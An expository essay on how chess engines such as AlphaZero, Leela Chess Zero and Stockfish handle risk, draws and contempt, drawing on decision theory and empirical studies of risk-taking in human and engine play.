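Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results in *Science* in December 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, which had won the main engine championship in 2016. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. It also won matches that began from common human openings, and one against a newer version of Stockfish.

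Players were at least as interested in how AlphaZero won as in the fact that it won. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the paper (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had studied thousands of its games, described pieces that "swarm around the opponent's king". He said that AlphaZero kept its own pieces active and its opponent's inactive, and that it sacrificed material early for gains that came much later. The shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu described moves that seemed to put AlphaZero's king in danger while the program remained in control.

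One of the games DeepMind published in 2017 shows a long-term sacrifice. AlphaZero, playing White, took a protected pawn with its bishop on move 30. After 30.Bxg6 Bxg5 31.Qxg5 fxg6, it had a queen, a rook and six pawns against a queen, a rook, a bishop and five pawns, which put it two points behind by Shannon's piece values. There was no mate in sight and no quick way to win the bishop back. AlphaZero pushed a pawn to f6, where it cramped Black's position, and Black's rook stayed on g8 for fifteen moves. AlphaZero then let Black exchange queens, which usually helps the side with more material, and moved its king up the board to e7 to support the pawn. The game ended after White's 52nd move, a pawn capture that finally brought White level on points. Under the rules of the match, Stockfish resigned only when it had scored its own position at least nine pawns down for ten moves in a row.

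In Spielmann's terms this was a real sacrifice. Even at 80,000 positions a second, its speed in that earlier match, AlphaZero could not have calculated every line of play over the next 22 moves in its minute of thinking time. It relied on its network's evaluation of unfinished positions, as Spielmann's players relied on their own judgement. Deep Blue's defenders could claim that it had calculated the whole race when it sent its knight after a pawn in 1996, but nobody could claim that AlphaZero had calculated every consequence of 30.Bxg6.

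The move therefore involved uncertainty. That doesn't show that AlphaZero tended towards high-variance play, and the match results don't suggest it did. It drew 84 per cent of its games and lost fewer than one in a hundred, so its play was not very risky, at least against this opponent.

### Why a single value is blind to variance

AlphaZero's design gives a stronger reason for doubt. A choice between a certain draw and an even chance of a win or a loss would best reveal an attitude to risk, but AlphaZero's evaluation gives both moves 0. It cannot choose the draw because it is safe or the gamble because it is exciting, since the two moves already have the same value when the program compares them.

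The same holds when the averages differ. Suppose AlphaZero's estimates are accurate and it has these two moves:

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Average result | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.69 |
| Quiet move | 12% | 83% | 5% | +0.07 | 0.17 |

The evaluation rates the sacrifice higher, even though it is six times as likely to lose. If the sacrifice won 35 per cent of the time and lost 30 per cent, its average would be +0.05 and the evaluation would rate the quiet move higher, although the variance would hardly change. A nervous player might refuse the sacrifice in both cases, and a gambler might play it in both. Economists use "risk-neutral" to describe someone who considers only the average outcome, and AlphaZero's evaluation is risk-neutral by construction.

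AlphaZero's designers chose to place a draw exactly halfway between a loss and a win, but they could have built it differently. Some later engines replaced the single value with separate estimates for a win, a draw and a loss. The inner layers of AlphaZero's network might also register how sharp a position is and use that to work out the average, and researchers have since looked for human concepts there. This is compatible with the argument, which shows only that any such information must affect the evaluation by changing the average.

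AlphaZero could also have acquired a preference for risk from outside its evaluation. When two moves score the same, the search tends to spend more time on the one that the network's move probabilities favour, and training then adjusts those probabilities towards what the search did. If AlphaZero happened to favour sharp moves early in its training, this feedback could in principle have kept reinforcing the habit wherever sharp and quiet moves were equally good. Spectators would then see a real and steady preference for variance, even though no part of the program counted variance in a move's favour.

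### Does the style "reflect the truth"?

If AlphaZero wasn't seeking risk, part of the explanation for the style Kasparov saw is Shannon's point from 1950 that a program's style depends on the weights in its evaluation. AlphaZero learned its weights from the results of its games, without anyone choosing them. They can vary with the position, so a bishop may be worth three pawns in one position and hardly anything in another.

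Kasparov went further, arguing that AlphaZero's style reflects the truth about chess because no programmer's prejudices shaped it. He was pleased to find the style dynamic and open like his own, when conventional wisdom had expected machines to approach perfection through endless dry manoeuvring and draws. His argument has considerable merit. If AlphaZero's network had greatly overrated active pieces, the program would have lost games because of it, and training would have lowered its estimates. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish, whose evaluation humans had largely designed, from a wide range of openings. The usual human view of material may well be too cautious.

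In the strictest sense, the only truth about a chess position is whether it is won, drawn or lost. Silver and colleagues note that people believe chess is a draw with best play. If so, many early positions offer several moves that keep the draw, some sharp and some quiet, and none is better than the others in this sense. Style consists largely of choices between such moves.

AlphaZero can tell a sharp drawn position from a quiet one because it learned from games in which players make mistakes. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes its value as an estimate of the result under the program's own current way of playing. Suppose a sharp position is a draw with best play, but defending it is harder than attacking. When AlphaZero plays itself, the defender makes mistakes and loses 20 per cent of the time, while the attacker loses 10 per cent. The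 attacker's average result is +0.10. A quiet drawn position where neither side errs is worth 0, so the program learns to head for the sharp one. It is still only maximizing its average result, and would head for the quiet position if attackers blundered more than defenders. The values it learns are accurate for AlphaZero playing itself with 800 simulations a move. Other players, or AlphaZero with hours to think, might make mistakes in different positions.

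AlphaZero's training may also have encouraged the active play that Sadler described. In training games, it chose moves at random in proportion to how often its search had visited them, at least in the opening, and it added noise to make itself explore. A side with only one good move was therefore much more likely to play a bad one by chance than a side with ten good moves. This made it valuable to have many good moves and to leave the opponent few.

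AlphaZero's averaging search pushes in the same direction. Suppose one position has a single move worth +0.50 and all its other moves are worth −0.50, while in another position every move is worth +0.45. Minimax rates the first position higher. If AlphaZero's search spends 90 per cent of its visits on the good move, the first position averages 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.50 = +0.40, so AlphaZero rates the second higher. On the opponent's turns the effect is reversed, and averaging raises the value of positions where the opponent has only one good reply. Slagle and Dixon had to add bonuses and penalties to minimax in 1970 to get much the same preferences. In AlphaZero they come from the averaging, and they fade as the search concentrates on the best moves. If the good move gets 99 per cent of the visits, the first position averages +0.49 and AlphaZero rates it higher, as minimax does.

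A program with these preferences would keep its own pieces mobile and restrict its opponent's, as AlphaZero did. It is hard to tell whether the preferences had a large effect on AlphaZero's style, because active pieces are good in chess anyway. The *Science* paper reports that separate training runs reached similar strength, but this doesn't show that they played in a similar style. A better test of Kasparov's claim would be to train AlphaZero again with less randomness and more time per move, and see whether it still gave up the bishop on move 30.

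## From 2019: engines that estimate draws and can be set to avoid them

AlphaZero assigned the same value to a certain draw as to an even chance of winning or losing. So did Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine that volunteers based on AlphaZero's published method. In February 2019 its developers changed the network to output separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss instead of one average result. A certain draw is now shown as 0/100/0 per cent, and an even chance of winning or losing as 50/0/50.

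That did not lead Leela to choose one move over the other. To compare moves, an engine still has to combine the three chances into one score, and if a draw counts as half a win, the two moves tie again. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, the developers added a "draw score" in March 2020, a setting that can make the search seek or avoid draws.

### What a draw is worth

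An engine choosing between two lines of play can count a loss as 0, a win as 1, and a draw as some number called the draw value.

| Line | Win | Draw | Loss | Score at draw value 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 75% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.65 |
| B | 45% | 25% | 30% | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.60 |

At 0.4, line A scores 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.50, and the engine plays B. At 0.6 it plays A. (Leela's own scale runs from −1 to 1, so a draw value of 0.4 corresponds to a draw score of −0.2.)

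Line B is line A with half of all the games changed from draws to equal numbers of wins and losses. The average number of points stays the same, but the variance more than triples, from 0.057 to 0.182. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2019) begins with the definition that most economists use: someone is risk averse if they prefer an action to any other with the same average benefit but a greater variance. By this definition, an engine with a draw value of 0.6 is risk averse about points, and one with a value of 0.4 is risk-seeking.

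The usual theory behind the definition is expected utility. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and assumes that people choose the action with the highest average utility. A risk-averse person's utility rises more slowly as the benefit grows. In chess, the first half point then adds more utility than the second, so a draw is worth more than 0.5. A player's draw value can be measured by finding which gambles the player would accept in place of a certain draw. A player with a draw value of 0.4 would accept any win-or-lose gamble with more than a 40 per cent chance of winning. Because chess has only three results, this one number describes the player's attitude to risk as fully as expected utility can.

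But an attitude to risk is always relative to some good, and here the good is ordinary chess points. If a tournament gives three points for a win and one for a draw, a draw is worth a third of a win. Line B then scores 0.53 and line A 0.45, so an engine that is risk-neutral in tournament points, meaning it only maximizes their average, plays B.

Armageddon games, which break ties, are the extreme case. Black wins the match if the game is drawn, so White has to count a draw as a loss. That makes line A worth 0.20 and line B worth 0.45, and even a very timid White should play B. Only two results matter, as in AlphaGo's matches, so two moves with the same chance of success can't differ in variance. We therefore can't infer White's taste for risk from a refusal to draw in such a game.

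Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story from the philosopher Bengt Hansson that raises a similar doubt about people. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he loves. He turns down an even chance of having three copies or none, and a decision analyst concludes that he is risk averse. The gambler calls this nonsense. He says he has trained himself to be neutral about risk, and he refused because he could lose his only copy, while two more would be almost worthless to him. Someone else might refuse the same bet because they hate gambling.

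Leela's draw value resembles the gambler's reason. It sets a price on one of the results, and the chances of the results then count in simple proportion. Stefánsson and Bradley think that an attitude to risk itself is something else, a desire about how the chances are distributed. Two more choices show the difference:

| Choice | Safer move (win/draw/loss) | Riskier move (win/draw/loss) |
|---|---|---|
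| First | 0/100/0 | 15/75/10 |
| Second | 75/25/0 | 90/0/10 |

In both choices, the riskier move exchanges a 25 per cent chance of a draw for a 15 per cent chance of a win and a 10 per cent chance of a loss. An engine with a draw value below 0.6 plays the riskier move both times, and one with a draw value above 0.6 plays the safer move both times. An imaginary engine that counts a draw as 0.5 and subtracts half the variance from the average would score the first pair at 0.500 and 0.494 and play the safer move, but score the second pair at 0.852 and 0.855 and play the riskier one. No draw value can reproduce this pattern. Many people also make choices that expected utility can't reproduce, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 by comparing people's preferences within two pairs of lotteries. By Stefánsson and Bradley's standard, the imaginary engine has an attitude to risk, but Leela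 doesn't, because it only assigns a value to draws.

### Contempt

The draw score disappointed Leela's developers because it had little effect on which openings the engine chose. A likely reason is that Leela had learned its estimates from games between equal opponents, where sensible openings have similar chances of a draw. For example, two openings with win/draw/loss percentages of 22/60/18 and 23/58/19 both average 0.52, and lowering the value of a draw from 0.5 to 0.4 separates them by only 0.002. Leela also did poorly in Armageddon games, since White has little chance of beating a strong modern engine from the normal starting position.

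Many older engines had a setting called contempt, which changed the score of draws found in their search. With contempt at 0.2 of a pawn, an engine scores a repetition of moves as −0.2 instead of 0. It plays on if its best alternative scores −0.1 and repeats if the best alternative scores −0.3. Contempt has no effect on a quiet position that will probably be drawn sixty moves later, because that draw is well beyond the search horizon.

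Stockfish, the engine that AlphaZero beat, also had a contempt option until its developers removed it in the early 2020s. Later versions, at least up to Stockfish 17 in 2024, calculate a number called "optimism" in the code. It rises with the engine's current score for its best move, and it adds more to the evaluation when more pieces are on the board. When Stockfish is ahead, this discourages exchanges, whereas Turing's ratio encouraged them. The number doesn't describe the opponent or estimate the chance of a draw.

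Leela's developers took a different approach in 2023. The user enters a rating for one player and the difference between the two players' ratings. (Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player 400 points ahead should score about 91 per cent.) Leela then adjusts its estimates to suit a game between those two players. A made-up example shows what this can do:

| Move | Against an equal | Average | Against a weaker player | Average |
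|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 10/85/5 | 0.525 | 16/81/3 | 0.565 |
| Sharp | 30/35/35 | 0.475 | 52/26/22 | 0.65 |

The engine plays the quiet move against an equal and the sharp move against the weaker player. It counts a draw as 0.5 both times, so it is risk-neutral in both cases. Only its estimate of the opponent has changed, as in Reibman and Ballard's 1983 model.

So Leela may play a sharp move because its draw value is low or because its contempt is high, and a spectator couldn't tell which from the move. Guala gives a human example in *Preferences*. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there because he likes it better. Their choices match although their preferences are opposite, because a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. If Tony learns that Vesuvio is open, he will go there instead. Similarly, Leela with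 high contempt goes back to the quiet move if the user enters equal ratings, while Leela with a low draw value may still prefer sharp play.

The contempt setting can also make an engine play more cautiously. In his instructions for using it, the grandmaster Sadler, who had earlier studied AlphaZero's games, suggested a negative value for finding solid lines against a much stronger opponent.

### Sadler and the pawn on g4

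In *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, Sadler (2024) set Leela to look for ideas for a White player rated 2700 against a Black player rated 2300, starting from an ordinary opening, the Slav Defence. After a long analysis, Leela recommended 1.d4 d5 2.c4 c6 3.Nc3 Nf6 4.Nf3 e6 5.g4, which offers a pawn that Black's knight can take.

Sadler had Stockfish and another engine, Komodo, play out positions after 5.g4. Neither used Leela's contempt, and both steered the game back to what he called "dull equality". He concluded that the idea needed an engine that "believes" in it. He then played Black himself against Leela, with the same contempt settings, accepted the pawn three times and lost all three games in under 30 moves. He was struck that Leela didn't exchange pieces to get back to a level position. It kept the tension and made calm preparatory moves, such as putting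 its king on b1, until he went wrong.

The games show a real change of style, but they are weak evidence that 5.g4 is good. In the third game Sadler didn't play the move he suspected was best, partly because a dull game would make a poor video. He was also much stronger than the opponent assumed in the settings, so the sacrifice worked even though that assumption was false.

The rating settings were also somewhat misleading. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* explains that the 2023 version handled ratings below 2800 badly. Sadler's figures were roughly equivalent to a 2300 player facing a 1950 player in the corrected version, which is probably more contempt than he intended. One reader of his instructions lowered the rating to 1800 or 2200 and reported that Leela moved its king out to c3 and back to c2 between moves 5 and 8. These moves resulted from nonsensical estimates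 by the rating model, though a spectator might have taken them for insolence.

Contempt also depends on search, because it changes Leela's estimates of results but not its network's initial estimates of which moves are worth examining. The developers therefore advised users to let Leela examine at least 10,000 positions. With less search, it may just recommend its usual openings.

### Playing without a piece

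Contempt proved most useful in odds games, where the stronger player starts without a piece. If Leela starts without a knight, a perfect opponent will almost certainly win, whatever Leela does. An engine that assumes perfect replies therefore has little reason to prefer lines that people find difficult.

Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* announced a bot (a program that plays online) that starts without a knight. Its settings described a game between a player rated 3300 and one rated 2800. In March 2024 it played ten fast games against the grandmaster David Navara, who won 7–3 by leaving it few chances for its speculative play. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reported that Navara had gone through more than 250 of the bot's games and written himself five rules, including to exchange queens when possible and keep positions "simple and quiet".

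Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, wrote in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they relied on contempt alone for the first year. Volunteers then trained special networks for particular handicaps, using hundreds of thousands of games in which a Leela network started a piece down against a network that imitated human play. According to another developer in the same discussion, the two networks never switched sides, so the new network learned strong play for one colour and human play for the other.

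The other improvement was a new kind of search, described in *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025). Joshi started from the observation that in games at queen odds, Leela's results improved with more search up to about 800 positions a move and then got worse. Deeper search found better moves for Leela but also better replies for the opponent, so Leela stopped setting problems that a human would have failed to solve.

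Joshi's method searches normally on the engine's own turns. On the opponent's turns, it searches normally until it has visited a position a set number of times, then freezes the proportions in which it has tried the replies. Suppose the limit is ten, and the search has tried a natural reply six times, a second reply three times and the refutation once. If these replies are worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 to the engine, the position averages 0.67. An ordinary search would spend nearly all its later visits on the refutation, and the value would fall towards 0.1. Joshi's search keeps dividing its visits 6:3:1, however bad the first two replies prove for the opponent.

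He tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

This is speculation in the full sense, because the frozen proportions model an opponent who makes mistakes and directly affect the choice of move. Jansen and the inventors of opponent-model search wanted something like this in the early 1990s. Joshi put the gain against people online at about 150 rating points.

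The method also increases variance, though it contains no term for variance. When Joshi had Leela play itself from the normal starting position, most games under ordinary search ended in draws. As he lowered the limit, both sides increasingly played for the other's mistakes. At a limit of about five, games with a winner were as common as draws, and at a limit of one they were more than two and a half times as common.

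The results against grandmasters changed quickly. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost a series of fast games at knight odds by 14–2 (The Spectator, *Man and machine*, 2025). He also drew a match of even faster games at queen odds, then lost 9½–4½ at rook odds (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). In blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50 since February 2025, the rook-odds bot won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025).

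Longer games are harder for the bots because people have time to find the right replies. At a classical time limit in Jerusalem, the rook-odds bot won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of only 2166. According to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, the grandmaster won a classical match at knight odds, although the bot scored evenly in the games it started without its g1 knight.

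In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 blitz games against a bot that gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20–14. For the next challenge, the bot would keep its queen and start without either knight. Kaufman expected more exciting games because he thought having a queen made the bot "more likely to take risks".

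This is sensible as a prediction, because a queen gives the bot more ways to create threats that the opponent may miss, so sharp lines gain more from the expected mistakes. But someone who thought the bot simply liked risk would wrongly expect it to avoid draws. Participants noticed that it usually allowed a draw by repetition when it was still far behind. If the bot estimates its average score at 0.3, a draw is better because it scores 0.5, so a bot that maximises its average score accepts the draw.

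In Jerusalem the bot let some weaker players escape with early draws in the same way. The Leela Chess Zero project explains that the bot's settings assume an opponent strong enough to score 50 per cent at the given odds. If the opening goes well for such an opponent, a draw looks attractive, but against a weaker player the bot would have done better to play on. The same assumption produces wild attacks in some positions and tame draws in others.

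### Does Leela represent risk?

To represent variance, an engine needs a state that tracks it separately from the average and that affects its choice of move for that reason. The win/draw/loss estimate goes a long way towards this. If *m* is the average result with a draw counted as ½, and *D* is the chance of a draw, then

variance = *m*(1 − *m*) − *D*/4

Among moves with the same average score, a higher chance of a draw always means less variance. Leela's three numbers are enough to calculate that variance exactly, unlike AlphaZero's single value.

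Whether Leela uses that information to handle risk depends on the draw value. We could test this by changing only line A's estimate inside the engine, from 20/75/5 to 45/25/30. With a draw value of 0.5, the score stays at 0.575, so the separate draw estimate has no effect on the choice of move. With a draw value of 0.4, the score rises by 0.05, which may be enough to change the move.

Even at 0.4, it is more accurate to say that Leela represents the chance of a draw than that it has a number for risk in general. A position at 98/0/2 has no draws and very little variance, because the engine nearly always wins. A low draw value penalises draws, so it doesn't penalise that position for being safe. Penalising draws amounts to favouring variance only when the averages are equal. This satisfies the economists' definition, which is about exactly those cases.

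The three estimates are even less informative about uncertainty. Suppose the network can't distinguish two equally common kinds of position, one always won and the other always lost. Its best estimate for both is 50/0/50, but a player who could tell them apart would see no variance in either. The estimate therefore combines uncertainty about the mistakes players will make with uncertainty due to the network's inability to judge the position, and the two can't be separated using the three numbers alone.

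Leela's settings can make the displayed numbers differ from the ones it uses to choose moves. One option lets the search favour aggressive lines while the screen shows an objective evaluation of them, so a spectator could not tell from that evaluation why Leela attacked.

### Two ways to read a preference

Economists disagree about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the two sides behaviourists and mentalists. Behaviourists think talk of preferences just redescribes what people choose. Mentalists think preferences are real states that help cause those choices, and that we can have evidence for them as we do for electrons.

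Dietrich and List don't discuss attitudes to risk, but the dispute they discuss easily applies to them. A behaviourist would call an engine risk-seeking if it regularly prefers B to A when their averages are equal, while a mentalist would ask what makes it do so.

The behaviourist is right about at least one difference inside engines. Suppose one engine scores each move as the chance of winning plus 0.4 times the chance of drawing. Another uses 0.6 times the chance of winning minus 0.4 times the chance of losing. The first score always equals the second plus 0.4, so the two engines rank all moves identically, even though we might say that the first dislikes draws and the second wants to win more than it fears losing. Dietrich and List accept that in such cases it matters little which formula we ascribe.

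Other differences do matter. Suppose a third engine counts a draw as 0.5 but learned in training to examine sharp moves first, so it plays B whenever A and B tie. In those ties it matches the engine with a draw value of 0.4. If we improve line A slightly, to 21/75/4, the third engine switches to A, because A now has the better average. The engine with the low draw value still plays B, by 0.55 to 0.51. A behaviourist can accept this result, since the engines differ in their choices, but we knew which choice to test because we knew how the engines work.

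Dietrich and List make this point with a dinner guest who likes large apples. The guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one. If the host removes the large apple, the guest takes the small one. These choices fit several explanations, such as politeness or a wish for approval, and the observer needs other evidence to choose between them. Dietrich and List see no good reason to rule such evidence out.

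Their main argument is that we normally accept that the things our best scientific theories refer to are real, unless we have reason to doubt the theories. The best theories of economic choice refer to preferences and beliefs, so we should provisionally accept that these are real. They also treat playing the right role as a sign of a mental state. Beliefs have the role of representing how things are, and preferences of motivating action.

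By that standard Leela does surprisingly well. Its three estimates play roughly the role of beliefs, and the draw value roughly that of a preference. Dietrich and List also borrow a distinction between models that only predict choices correctly and models that match the process behind them. Expected utility theory matches Leela's process quite closely, since the engine combines estimated chances with a value for each result, whereas the theory often fails even to predict what people choose.

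Guala thinks that this makes mental states too easy to have, because if playing the right role is enough, robots and plants can have them too. He treats preferences as dispositions that quite different mechanisms can produce, and leaves it to psychology to explain the human ones. This account suits chess engines better than either side's view because it doesn't require us to decide whether they have minds. We can say that Leela prefers variance at a draw value of 0.4, and that the engine with the sharp habit prefers it only in ties.

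Philosophers still disagree about whether such a preference explains anything. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, defends the behaviourist view, arguing that preferences defined by behaviour can explain choices causally, and can do so well when many different mechanisms could produce them. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects three strategies for rescuing the behaviourist theory.

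Guala's mention of plants has some experimental support. Pembroke College, Oxford's *Professor Alex Kacelnik Co-Authors Ground-Breaking Paper on Risk Sensitivity in Pea Plants* describes a 2016 experiment in which researchers from Oxford and Tel-Hai College in Israel divided the roots of pea plants between two pots, one with a steady supply of nutrients and one with a variable supply. The plants favoured the variable pot when nutrients were scarce on average and the steady pot when they were plentiful. In a press release that The Christian Science Monitor's *Is this pea plant better at making decisions than you are?* (2016) quoted, Kacelnik said that, as far as the team knew, nobody had shown an adaptive response to risk in an organism without a nervous system before.

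The pattern makes sense for a plant that needs a minimum amount to survive. If it needs 10 units and the steady pot supplies 8, a pot that supplies either 4 or 12 gives it a chance to survive. AlphaGo's moves followed a similar pattern when it was ahead or behind. The researchers warned that the plants might not have evolved to deal with variance at all. Part of the effect may come from how roots respond to nitrogen.

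Suppose, to simplify, that root growth rises with the square of the nitrogen supply at low levels. A steady supply of 2 units gives a growth of 4, while a supply that alternates between 1 and 3 gives an average of (1 + 9)/2 = 5. At high levels, suppose that growth rises only with the square root. A steady 16 units again gives 4, but alternating between 4 and 28 gives an average of about 3.6. The plant puts more root into the variable pot in the first case and the steady pot in the second, although nothing in it measures variance.

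Those growth curves play the same role as Leela's draw value. Variance is better if the middle amount yields less than the average of the two extremes, and steadiness is better if it yields more. Unlike the pea, Leela has explicit estimates of the chances, so its programmers could penalize variance itself with a line or two of code.

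## From 2020: measuring risk in the moves themselves

Economists and psychologists who study risk-taking in chess work from the games alone, because they can't inspect a human player's thinking the way programmers can inspect how Leela treats draws. Their methods don't depend on what the player had in mind, so the same methods might also work on an engine.

### Risk in the first move

The simplest method looks only at how White begins. Chassy and Gobet (2020), in *Influence of Experts' Domain-specific Knowledge on Risk Taking in Adversarial Situations*, separated open games, which start with 1.e4, from closed games, which start with 1.d4, 1.c4 or 1.Nf3. From 1,474,378 games played between 2002 and 2007, they worked out how widely the results were spread. The averages in this table follow from their percentages:

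| Type of game | White wins | Draw | White loses | White's average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 39.58% | 26.75% | 33.66% | 0.530 | 0.427 |
| Closed | 38.91% | 30.16% | 30.93% | 0.540 | 0.416 |

Open games had the larger standard deviation (the square root of the variance), so Chassy and Gobet called 1.e4 the risky choice. In 73,341 games from a later year, played by people rated between 1600 and 2399, White made the risky choice 54.4 per cent of the time. The share fell from about 57 per cent among amateurs to 52 per cent among masters, and Chassy and Gobet concluded that players become more cautious as they improve.

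This is a rather weak measure of variance, since the variance of open games is only about 5 per cent higher than that of closed games. White also scored one point more per hundred games with the closed openings, so masters may have played 1.e4 less often because they knew closed openings score better, rather than out of caution. Fashion is another possible explanation, especially for the differences between experts from 11 civilizations that Chassy and Gobet reported earlier in *Risk taking in adversarial situations*.

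The method would often measure other people's choices if it were applied to an engine, because many engines take their first moves from a book that a person compiled, and tournament organisers often set the openings.

### Risk in the opponent's replies

*Risk-taking in adversarial games*, Holdaway and Vul's study of a billion online games, measures the risk of individual moves. Carow and Witzig (2024) describe the method in *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess*. For each move, Holdaway and Vul took the replies that people had played more than 100 times and had an engine evaluate the position each one led to. They weighted the replies by how often people chose them and measured how much the evaluations varied.

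Suppose a move allows two replies, one worth +2 pawns to the player and the other −2. If half of all opponents find the stronger reply, the one worth −2, the variance is 4. If 90 per cent find it, the variance is 1.44. If everyone finds it, the variance is 0 and the move is simply bad. The measure therefore captures variance that comes from the opponent. Speculative moves will often score highly, but so will moves by players who never noticed the strong reply.

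Holdaway and Vul found that people's risk-taking depends on the state of the game and on the opponent, and that experts and novices adjust to their opponents differently. Players also chose riskier moves after a blunder. Their method would work on an engine only in positions that many people have reached, which are mostly in the opening. Human replies are also a poor guide to what another engine will play.

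Carow and Witzig wanted a measure that would work in positions nobody had seen before. They trained a neural network on about two million games by players rated at least 2400. It predicts how much a strong human will lose through error in a given position, in hundredths of a pawn. To score a move, they took Stockfish's top five replies, predicted how difficult the position after each would be for the player who made the move, and calculated the variance of the five predictions.

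A player can be too cautious to play the best move. In a 2021 World Cup game between Brkic and Barrientos, Black could attack White's king with 21...f4 or play the quieter 21...b6. The variance was 445 for the attack and 23 for the quiet move. Black played the quiet move, although the attack was the best move and Stockfish rated it more than a pawn higher.

Carow and Witzig applied the measure to about 162,000 moves from six World Cups, leaving out forced and obvious ones and accounting for how risky the player's other good moves were. Tied World Cup matches continue with faster games, which let them estimate the effect of having less time. Each minute less on the clock reduced the variance by 0.12 per cent. Players had 57 minutes left on average in the slow games and 17 in the first tiebreak games, which implies a reduction of about 5 per cent. The effect was more than twice as large in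 games that a player had to win to stay in the tournament. After a mistake that worsened their position by at least half a pawn, players' next moves were about 10 per cent riskier.

In a simple comparison of clock times and risk, by contrast, players with less time took more risk. Carow and Witzig attributed this to players spending more time on risky moves, which leaves them with less. They also avoided concluding that hurry makes people timid. Someone with two minutes left may sensibly avoid a difficult position that they would have welcomed with an hour to think.

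Their measure combines variance with uncertainty, because it tracks how much the player's own chance of making a mistake depends on the reply. Researchers often group these ideas. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), which maps research on how humans, engines and language models play chess, for example, puts "calibration, risk, or uncertainty" under one heading.

The difficulty predictions are based on human mistakes, so they would be wrong for an engine. Carow and Witzig also tried using the variance of Stockfish's evaluations instead, and got a similar result. This version needs no human data and would work on an engine unchanged, but it can rate a routine exchange as risky. Suppose White captures a pawn. If Black recaptures, the position is level, and after any of Black's other four replies White is a pawn ahead. The evaluations are 0, 100, 100, 100 and 100, with a variance of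 1,600. A quiet move followed by evaluations of 0, 10, 10, 20 and 20 has a variance of 56. The measure therefore rates the exchange about 29 times as risky as the quiet move, though few players would see so large a difference.

There seems to be no published comparison of engines that uses either Holdaway and Vul's measure or Carow and Witzig's.

### Tension on the board

Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, compared engines with people. They turned each position into a network, with links between pieces that attack or defend one another and between pieces and the empty squares they guard. Their measure of tension is the network's largest eigenvalue, which measures how quickly the number of routes along the links grows with each step. Three pieces linked in a chain have a tension of √2, or about 1.41. Linking the two ends raises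 it to 2, because each piece then has two links.

They compared 1,200 games by grandmasters with 1,200 games between Stockfish and Leela. Tension peaked higher in the human games, probably because grandmasters memorise sharp opening lines, but it stayed high for longer in the engine games. The grandmasters made captures on 20.2 per cent of their moves, compared with 13.0 per cent for the engines.

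This measure works on engines unchanged because it needs only the position. However, it doesn't directly capture any of the three senses of risk. A tense position offers many chances to go wrong, but the measure doesn't show how likely a particular player is to do so. Tension was even higher in 300 games of random moves, where nobody was gambling. It also differed little between drawn and decisive engine games, so it is a poor guide to how much an engine's results vary.

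The comparison also wasn't quite even, because the main human sample came from rapid and blitz games, while the engines typically had two hours each. Slow human games showed a similar pattern, though. Tension rose steadily with rating among people and tended to rise with search depth in games between copies of Stockfish, so engines may keep the tension simply because they are strong enough to play tense positions well.

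To check this, Cerioli and colleagues limited Stockfish to searching one to five plies and compared it with people of about the same estimated strength. Stockfish's games still had more tension. This suggests a real difference in style, but they acknowledged that their ratings for the weakened engine were only coarse approximations.

### Equal for engines but not for people

Two moves with the same engine evaluation can give a human opponent very different problems. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, compared White's actual results with those predicted by the players' ratings in 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish put within a tenth of a pawn of equality. The games were played on the website Lichess in October 2025. The typical gap was only about 0.018 points per game. In 71 positions, however, the gap was at least 0.05 points, and in the same direction, in each of two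 groups of games that had no player accounts in common.

A program that used these gaps to choose moves could speculate without playing a worse move, as Jansen's could when it chose between equally good moves. Its average score against people would improve, but its results wouldn't necessarily vary more. Park's figures don't show that the positions cause the gaps, because people who choose a line may have studied it. The side with worse results also spent longer thinking, which fits both explanations.

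Park tested six ways of measuring sharpness from engine analysis. Three modestly separated the 71 positions from the rest, but some quiet positions also had large gaps. ChessEngineLab's *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL* measures sharpness another way, from Leela's win/draw/loss estimates. Of two positions that Stockfish scored at about −0.5, one had a sharpness of 1.8 and the other 0.14. This score comes close to measuring variance and works on any engine's moves, though it depends on Leela's evaluation of the position.

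### Ranking engines by aggression

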